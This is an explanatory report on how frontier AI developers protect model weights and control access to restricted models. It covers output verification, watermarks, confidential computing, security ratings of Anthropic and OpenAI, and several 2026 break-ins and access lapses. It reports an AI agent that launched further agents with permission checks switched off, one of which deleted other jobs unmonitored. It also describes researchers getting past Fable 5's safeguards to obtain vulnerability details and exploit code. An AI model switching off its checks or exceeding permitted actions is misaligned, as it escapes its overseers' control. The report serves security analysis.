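False alarms may be a bigger expense. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B as below 10⁻² (1 per cent) in their abstract but as 10⁻² per cent (0.01 per cent) in their list of contributions. A service that checked all of its 100 billion tokens a day would get up to a billion false flags daily at the first rate and 10 million at the second. Nobody could investigate that many flags individually, so the company would have to look for users or machines with unusually many. The researchers leave open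 how best to combine the flags.

The guarantee holds only if the intruder does not control the verification server or the log and cannot predict which answers the company will check. Every outgoing message must also match an incoming request. The researchers let outside attackers choose the seed in their threat model, but later assume that nobody can influence it. This inconsistency matters because someone who controls the seed can influence which answers look honest.

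The measurements also come from ordinary prompts and models far smaller than the leading proprietary ones. A determined intruder might find prompts that let more tokens pass. Many commercial services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to check, and some versions of it would also let more tokens pass. The results are a good reason to build such a system, but they don't show that a frontier developer would get the same 200-fold slowdown.

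Even a perfect check would not detect data that leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers or a developer's laptop. It also would not stop distillation, which uses genuine answers.

### Changing or marking the file

All the transfer times so far are for a file sent at full size. Brown and colleagues found that compression could greatly shorten the time a theft would take. They also tested three ways of altering the weights to protect them.

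One defence is to train the model a little more so that its weights are harder to compress. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder, which would lengthen a theft by roughly the same proportion. Another defence is to keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. Researchers found that an attacker could undo the rearrangement, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder than rebuilding one layer.

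The third is a forensic watermark, a hidden marker in the weights that records when and where the company installed that copy. The team needed a tenth of a second to calculate one for a single layer. They could still read the complete marker after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test whether someone could remove it on purpose. Brown and colleagues consider the watermark the most attractive of the three because it takes little computation and is fairly robust. If a stolen copy turns up, the company could use the marker to identify which data centre to investigate, though the watermark doesn't prevent theft.

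### Sealing the weights while they run

It is better to prevent an intruder from reading the weights at all. With confidential computing, the program that runs the model decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area of the hardware. Before the weights arrive, the hardware issues a signed record of the software running in the sealed area, a step called attestation. The key management system compares this record with the version the company approved and releases the decryption key only if they match.

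The loss of speed depends heavily on the setup. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4 to 8 per cent drop in throughput (the amount of text a machine produces in a given time) on Nvidia's H100 chips. The loss shrank when the chip handled more requests at once or longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that identified transfers between the main processor and the AI chip as an important source of the slowdown.

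Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that confidential computing reduced the performance of Nvidia's B200 chips by about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system, but by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software settings. For example, a service that needs 100,000 chips would need about 3,100 more to make up for a 3 per cent loss, and about 43,000 more for a 30 per cent loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this technology, so independent tests would be useful.

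The sealed area also keeps out the company's own security staff. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the areas of AI security they considered. But the paper also lists practical obstacles, including managing keys at scale and investigating an incident without being able to inspect the sealed area.

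Confidential computing doesn't encrypt the weights everywhere. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that current Nvidia chips control access to their own memory but leave the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the model too much. Someone with physical access to the chip who gets past the access controls could read them. The protection also extends only as far as the chip maker's own connections. If a model runs across several racks joined by an ordinary network, the weights are exposed on that network, and they are exposed on any machine in the group that lacks confidential computing.

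Attestation proves that the approved software is running, but not that the software is free of flaws or of code an insider added before approval. The model's answers also have to leave the sealed area, so a company still needs to control what goes out.

Confidential computing can also give a company a reason to take more risks with its weights. Gekker and colleagues note that it would let developers run closed models on hardware they don't own, including customers' servers. That would open up new sales, but it would also create more copies of the weights and give more people physical access to the machines holding them, and this protection is weakest against people with that access.

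### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make unencrypted weights less useful to someone who reads them from outside. Serving software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes a raw copy of the memory fairly easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across the chip's memory. The serving software keeps a map so it can still find everything. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the connection to the chip with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

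The team tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and found no measurable delay in ordinary use. Each reshuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the extra traffic lengthened loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. Without CloakLM, the researchers could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours, but with it they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

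These results are promising against the two known attacks the team tried, but the team only emulated one of them, using a small image classifier instead of a language model. Eight hours is also a short time for a state, which could work on a copy for months and develop methods aimed at CloakLM. Jain and colleagues describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They assume that the machine running the model is trustworthy, so an intruder who takes over its operating system can read the map and put the weights back in order. Rinberg and colleagues assume instead that the intruder already controls that machine, so a company could use both defences.

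### Hardware that never releases the weights

Banks keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, devices that use a key without revealing it. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar device for AI, a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside a tamper-resistant case. The experts ranked it eighth in importance.

Confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A simpler alternative would be a hardware module with no operating system or drivers, only fixed circuits that accept a request and return an answer. The company would load the weights into a write-once store. Only fixed pathways, designed to keep weight data from leaking, would connect that store to the separate memory for requests and answers. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything except run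 the model. Because the module would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its design is secure, which is hardly practical for an ordinary AI chip.

The module is still a proposal. It would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip, whereas a bank's device does fairly simple calculations. Researchers would also have to work out how much a long series of answers reveals about the weights and find ways to limit this, such as returning only the chosen tokens and withholding their probabilities. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. If that work began in July 2026, when the agenda appeared, it would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030, and the complete module would probably take longer. The SL5 standard aims to provide protection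 by 2028 or 2029, so its users can't count on having the module by then.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a target slowdown of less than 10 per cent, but nobody can measure the real figure until a prototype exists. Fixed circuits may also be unable to run next year's model designs, which would be a serious drawback for companies that change their models every few months. And because the module only runs finished models, the weights would still spend weeks or months on ordinary training hardware first, where a thief could steal them.

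## How well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their weights today

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

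### The December 2026 assessment

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied both companies' security practices. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what a company needs against a state such as China. To improve, they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and give fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow their work on new models. Rosen also thinks they need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the US government.

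Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". According to newmoney's *Ευάλωτες σε Κινέζους χάκερ η OpenAI και η Anthropic*, she sees a large gap between the risks the companies acknowledge in public and the resources they put into addressing them.

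Neither company disputed the rating in its response. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had worked hard to protect its models and had invested more in recent months. It called defence against states a matter of national security that needs continued cooperation between industry and government. OpenAI said that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including its own most advanced AI systems.

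The rating is plausible but imprecise. "Just below SL3" could mean that a company lacks two of the 262 controls in RAND's proposal for that level, or fifty, and a missing control matters much more if it would have protected the only route to the weights. It is also unclear whether the assessors went through a list of measures or judged which attackers the companies could stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an earlier commentary from 2026, put frontier companies at roughly the same level. Anthropic had already conceded much of the point in August, which is better support for the rating.

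### What Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports, which assess the dangers its models pose and the measures it takes against them. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and included controls against weight theft among the company's safeguards. The second came out on 14 August 2026 and covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. A cybersecurity blog summarised the second report's appendix on weight security in a commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

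Anthropic's protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies. Their scope excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-days, which combine several unknown software flaws to get from one system to the next. Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer met the higher bar of stopping these attackers too.

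Anthropic's statement about itself is credible because it is embarrassing. Its statement about its competitors deserves less weight, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and looks better if none of them has done more. However, the December assessment of OpenAI is consistent with that statement.

Anthropic's standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), is easily confused with RAND's SL3. SL3 covers attacks by insiders who already have access, while ASL-3 does not require protection against sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which may be part of what "just below" means.

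The appendix lists ten controls:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow the transfer of a very large file out of the system |
| Two-party approval for weight access | Stops one person from getting at the weights alone |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets a machine run only programs the company has approved |
| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless without a physical device |
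| Device authorisation | Limits access to approved computers |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Shortens the time in which a hijacked login works |
| Network source policies | Reject privileged operations from unapproved locations |
| Cloud storage location restrictions | Limit where in the cloud data may go |
| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in one part of the network from reaching the rest |
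| Centralised monitoring with anomaly detection | Alerts security staff to unusual activity |

The keys, device checks, hourly logins and source policies all make a stolen login less useful. That helps against the attackers in scope, since criminals often get in with stolen credentials. But they do little against an engineer who logs in from their own desk with their own key. Against that person, Anthropic has to rely mainly on the second approver, the cap on outgoing data and the monitoring.

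Anthropic's list does not include confidential computing, which would hide the weights of a running model from an intruder. Yet RAND put it among the first measures to adopt, and Anthropic co-wrote a paper on it in 2025. Anthropic may use it without listing it.

Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, and the public version does not identify the six. The company has a good reason to hide these exceptions, since they could help thieves. But they also determine how well a control protects the weights. A reader can't tell, for example, whether the cap on outgoing data covers every site that holds the weights, or whether someone can waive the second approval in an emergency.

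An outside reviewer with access to the full text could judge this without the text being made public. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

The August report describes an incident that exposed a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so it learned of them from the deletion. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no record to confirm this.

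Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights, and the monitoring of AI agents is separate from the controls on weight access. But catching a patient insider requires records of what happens on a company's most sensitive machines, and Anthropic had none in this case. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping their checks, but its monitoring of AI use still does not cover every employee or all activity on sensitive machines.

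### Who counts as an insider

The exclusion of insiders dates from May 2025, when Anthropic first applied the standard. That month, the company announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under ASL-3. The standard has one part on misuse and another on theft. In the part on theft, which comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published rules on which safeguards go with which capabilities, Anthropic promised that it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

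The word "most" limits that promise. The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision dated 14 May 2025, in which the company clarified that sophisticated insiders were also out of scope.

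Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill. The term covers insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access.

This led to a public dispute about the cloud companies. Anthropic runs its models on machines owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, which also compete with it. A critic argued online that many people at these companies have physical or digital access to machines that process the weights, and that some of them, especially senior executives, also have a motive to steal them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, and the critic said it was breaking its policy if it was not protected against the cloud companies. If their staff counted as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion was far wider than most readers of the policy would have guessed.

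Two people at Anthropic replied, and their answers are hard to reconcile. One said that the threat was out of scope, that the May update made this clear, and that the partners did not have thousands of people with authorised access to the weights. The other thought that the attackers in scope included partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and believed that Anthropic was highly protected against them. They stressed that this was a personal impression, that the decision was up to others, and that they did not know in detail how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They also said that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

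The critic conceded that the number of people at issue might be in the tens rather than the hundreds, depending on who has authorised access, but the two sides did not settle the matter. On the second reply's reading, Anthropic claims to be protected against a technician who can open the machine. That is a strong claim, because confidential computing is weakest against physical access. On the first reading, Anthropic makes no such claim, but the weights then depend on the cloud companies' own discipline. The critic was right that a customer or legislator who read only the promise about "most attackers" would not have known that it might not cover attacks by staff of the companies that house the machines.

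Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* has since reported that implementing ASL-3 as a whole proved feasible, though that standard left out the attackers who are hardest to stop.

Anthropic's original reason for leaving out states is also weaker now. It expected a model of Opus 4's class to add little to what a state could already do, but in 2026 it described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. A state with a large hacking force has an obvious use for such a model, particularly without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. By August Anthropic was instead justifying the exclusion by saying that no developer could yet meet the higher standard. That may well be true, but it leaves open how much harm a stolen model would cause.

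### Why Anthropic expects the problem to grow

Anthropic gave three reasons in August for expecting the weights to become harder to protect.

The company's computing capacity is spreading over more providers, whose security is uneven, and a thief can choose the weakest site. Growth in sales therefore makes it harder to follow RAND's advice to keep only a few copies of the weights.

Models are also improving faster than defences. An attacker with a better model can attempt more, while the defender may need months to replace equipment or rebuild a network. Defenders have the same models, and OpenAI counts its own among its defences, but a company that finds a flaw in an afternoon may still need weeks to test and install the repair on every machine. An attacker can use the flaw in the meantime.

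The remaining reason is that closing the easier ways to get at a model's abilities can give anyone who still wants them without safeguards more reason to steal the weights. Anthropic is closing these ways by checking its customers more strictly, limiting their option to have no record kept of their requests, and making distillation harder.

The strength of this effect depends on the alternatives. A criminal who only wants a model that never refuses can download an open-weight one at no risk. Stealing a proprietary model makes sense only if it is well ahead of open-weight models in the field the thief cares about, so the pressure should be greatest on the models with the most dangerous abilities.

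Restricting such a model to selected users does not necessarily reduce the number of machines that hold its weights. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the restricted Mythos 5 and the more widely available Fable 5 have identical weights and differ only in that Fable 5 has more classifiers around it. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5.

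### What OpenAI has done

Most of what is known about OpenAI's security comes from people who spoke to journalists. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI began a broad tightening of its security in 2024 and sped it up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models by distillation. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* and a fuller account by the Ukrainian outlet Babel describe the main measures.

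OpenAI has used "information tenting", which limits knowledge of a project to approved members. While the company was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI also moved much of its technology onto computers disconnected from the internet and other networks, and required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms.

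OpenAI adopted a deny-by-default rule for the weights themselves, under which nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval. An ordinary network blocks only the connections known to be dangerous, so an intruder needs just one route that nobody thought of. Deny-by-default keeps such routes closed. However, the rule does not cover approved connections, and a commercial model always has at least one for answering customers.

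OpenAI also hired more security staff. In 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, to its board to help oversee defence against cyber threats. That October it made Dane Stuckey its chief information security officer, a post he had previously held at the software company Palantir.

These measures only partly address OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek. Tenting and offline computers protect research and weights, but distillation requires only the model's answers. The measures are more useful against spies and disloyal staff. Tenting, as the newspaper described it, has features of both the second and third of RAND's five levels for protecting research secrets.

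A Reuters investigation in November 2026 suggests that OpenAI's internal limits on access to project information had large gaps. The investigation, carried by The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. Employees had warned company leaders and the board about security lapses since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size used to offer some protection, because a thief would have struggled to find anything in it, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

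Three of the sources also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these sandboxes, they said, without anyone checking whether the change had created a vulnerability.

OpenAI disputes part of this. It said that the shared repository excludes the model weights and some of its code, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may protect the weights well but not the knowledge related to them. The sources describe past practice, and some were former employees who may not know what has changed.

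OpenAI made a substantial change in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one person. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". Engineers can repair software and close accounts in a sprint, but the higher RAND levels depend on work they cannot complete in one, such as rebuilding data centres and developing new chips.

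### Break-ins that stopped short of the weights

Several people gained more access to these companies in 2026 than they should have. None of them is known to have reached any weights, but their methods provide some evidence of whether the rating is accurate.

In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. The firm said that through those accounts they got into some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks. Three people with a commercial model are a much weaker threat than the ten-person criminal group that SL3 should stop. Their success shows that a small team could reach material that might help it plan a further attack. The repository presumably had weaker protection than the weights, so the break-in doesn't establish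 that OpenAI's protection of its weights is below SL3.

Anthropic had a similar case in late October, when a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked the company and read internal Slack channels in which employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data included some business contact information and basic user account records, but did not confirm or deny the claim about the models. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to questions.

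In October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer at the time of the alleged offence. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet tested these accusations. If they are true, the case combines two attacks from RAND's list, a wiretap and an employee with outside ties. None of the ten controls that Anthropic lists would protect against a hidden recorder.

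In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. As far as is known, he did not take any model weights.

### Why no known theft is weak evidence of safety

The *International AI Safety Report* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no incident in 2026 has added one. According to Anthropic, the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview in April used a stolen key and took no weights. newmoney notes that the December rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack, not whether anyone has stolen a model.

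The company has to notice a theft before the public can learn of it. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company has to look for traces in records of logins and network traffic. Those records help only if the company kept them and someone reads them.

Companies do not always disclose break-ins. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only channels open to the whole company. It told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the system held no customer data, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which relays a 2024 New York Times report. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later. A theft of weights would be far more serious and harder to hide, but the company would also have more reason to hide it.

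The thief might also reveal the theft. A hobbyist or an activist probably would. LLaMA and the Mistral model both appeared on a public message board soon after they leaked. A criminal group would have to offer the weights to buyers, any of whom might disclose the theft. An intelligence service could secretly run the model on its own machines for years.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that someone stole a given model last year. If 90 per cent of such thefts become public within the year, and no theft of this model has become public, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. If only 20 per cent become public, it drops to about 8 per cent. The 90 per cent rate might fit thefts by hobbyists, and the 20 per cent rate thefts by a state.

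The lack of reported thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that hobbyists and activists have not stolen a leading model. It is much weaker evidence that states have not, and Anthropic admits it cannot reliably stop them.

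## Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of restricted release

A company can protect a model's weights from theft and still fail to control who uses the model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had chosen, because it considered the model too good at hacking to sell to everyone. Other people were soon using it as well.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

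Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety test results. This one was 244 pages long and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first Anthropic had published for a model it had not released commercially.

Anthropic held the model back because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company said AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-days in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes this to the model's general coding ability, since a model that can understand and change a complex program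 can also find its flaws. This makes the ability to find flaws hard to separate from the coding ability customers pay for.

If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders would have started searching the same software for flaws at the same time. Defenders need longer because they also have to repair the flaws they find. Anthropic hoped to offset that disadvantage by giving defenders the model first.

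### What the partners did with it

Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use. It also gave $4 million to open-source software security groups.

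By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200.

The count covers flaws that partners found, and a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. Mozilla's work on Firefox is better evidence of a benefit, because Mozilla fixed hundreds of vulnerabilities. But Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* points out that other models might have found them too. To settle that, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same effort. If the older model found most of the flaws, the fixes would still have made Firefox safer. But attackers could have found those flaws without Mythos, so withholding it would have done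 little to protect Firefox users before the flaws were fixed.

### Two accounts of the unauthorised access

Bloomberg broke the news of the unauthorised access about two weeks after the launch. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, members of a private Discord channel got in on the day of the announcement. They used the login of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and information from a data leak at the AI start-up Mercor. They had the model build simple websites and did not use it for hacking. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and describes the contractor's employer as a firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating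 a report of access through a vendor's environment.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling vendors (outside firms whose workers produce and rate training material) exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. For roughly two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview through the vendor's environment rather than the service that paying customers use, and the model was running without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. After an outside tip, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. It said nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

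These are probably two accounts of one incident, though Anthropic has not publicly confirmed it. Both place the access in April, in a vendor's environment, and both involve Mythos Preview and other models. SiliconANGLE's article appeared on 22 April, 15 days after the date on the system card, which matches the two weeks of exposure in Anthropic's account. The outside tip could have been a reporter's question to the company.

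The two accounts differ in their details, however. Bloomberg's source described one contractor's login and a group of his acquaintances, while Anthropic described several contractors, more than one vendor and a flaw in a platform. Members of the group may have known only about the login they were using, but not how the key behind it had leaked. If the accounts describe separate incidents, Anthropic's position is worse, because it lost control of the same restricted model twice in a month.

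Anthropic revoked the outsiders' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then they had been able to use the model for about two weeks, and someone outside the company apparently had to alert Anthropic.

The incident did no known harm, mainly because of what these users chose to do. A criminal with the same access could have spent two weeks looking for flaws in a bank's software. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Zvi agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, and would worry more that someone had collected the model's answers to train another model.

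### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The Risk Report also describes a much larger failure at the same kind of vendor. Between May 2025 and April 2026, no traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms went through the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

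The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording which requests the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had no warnings to follow up. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for 11 months, and the company's February Risk Report did not consider the platforms as a source of risk.

The vendors, not Anthropic, screened these workers. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the weapon-makers the company plans for. Anthropic added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that work as a red-teamer, someone paid to provoke harmful answers, would have been enough.

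Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the workers had written during those months for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from organised red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a handful covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

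This is fairly good evidence that ordinary workers did not use the gap to build weapons. The evidence is weaker for red-teamers, the job Anthropic thought a weapon-maker could have obtained. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations that the search had marked, or about 8 per cent. If ten of the 378 had come from a real weapon-maker posing as a tester, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43 per cent of the time. The search could also have missed someone who asked only harmless-looking questions, because it examined the workers' side of the conversation.

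Anthropic's other reason for thinking the gap did little damage is that most of the conversations were short, and it believes a weapon-maker would need weeks of sustained help. But the 50,000 people averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, or 133 million in total, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. Zvi objects that a person stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

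The failure led Anthropic to revise its published February assessment, which had called the risk from these weapons very low. Anthropic now thinks the risk was low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps of the same kind exist.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic started selling a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic at first released Mythos 5 only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

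Anthropic was planning such tiers by October 2024. Its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from that month to relax safeguards for selected partners after checking how trustworthy they were and whether their work was beneficial. This vetting would compensate for the relaxed safeguards.

Fable 5 depends on its classifiers to keep the public from using Mythos-level hacking skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, so a user who gets past them may only unlock something harmless. Programmers with legitimate questions also get refusals as a result. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

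### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the American government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

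Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had brought "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

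Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. In its own tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. This is the right comparison, because a bypass matters much less if it provides only what anyone can get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

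To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic then proposed that the industry score bypasses by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. If the government had already agreed to such a scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the score before the models went offline.

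The suspension also showed that a company can reserve a model for a group of people only if it can tell who belongs to the group. Anthropic had checked its Mythos partners as organisations, but those checks did not establish the nationality of each employee who sent a request.

### Astra and the second generation of tiers

OpenAI restricted its next model in a similar way in the autumn. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of the model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High in its safety framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities, and gave a wider public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.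 As with Fable 5, the safety of the public version depends on how reliably it refuses.

By November 2026 Anthropic had replaced the invitation list with an application process. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists can apply for access through separate verification programmes. The price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. These changes should help more defenders, but they also give Anthropic more applicants to check and more users to monitor.

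The new programmes cover more than the Mythos models because publicly available models have caught up with earlier restricted ones. On CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skill, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the general public, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7 per cent for the restricted Mythos 5.1. The scores are Anthropic's own, but they suggest that the company can no longer contain dangerous hacking skills by restricting one model and has to rely on the safeguards around every strong model it sells.

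### A model with no outside users

Anthropic has also kept one model entirely to itself. The August Risk Report calls it Model 2 and describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead. Staff use both models heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation.

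Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Model 2 is therefore not proof that Anthropic withholds whatever is too dangerous to sell. Zvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised it for internal work, or may consider it too capable to release.

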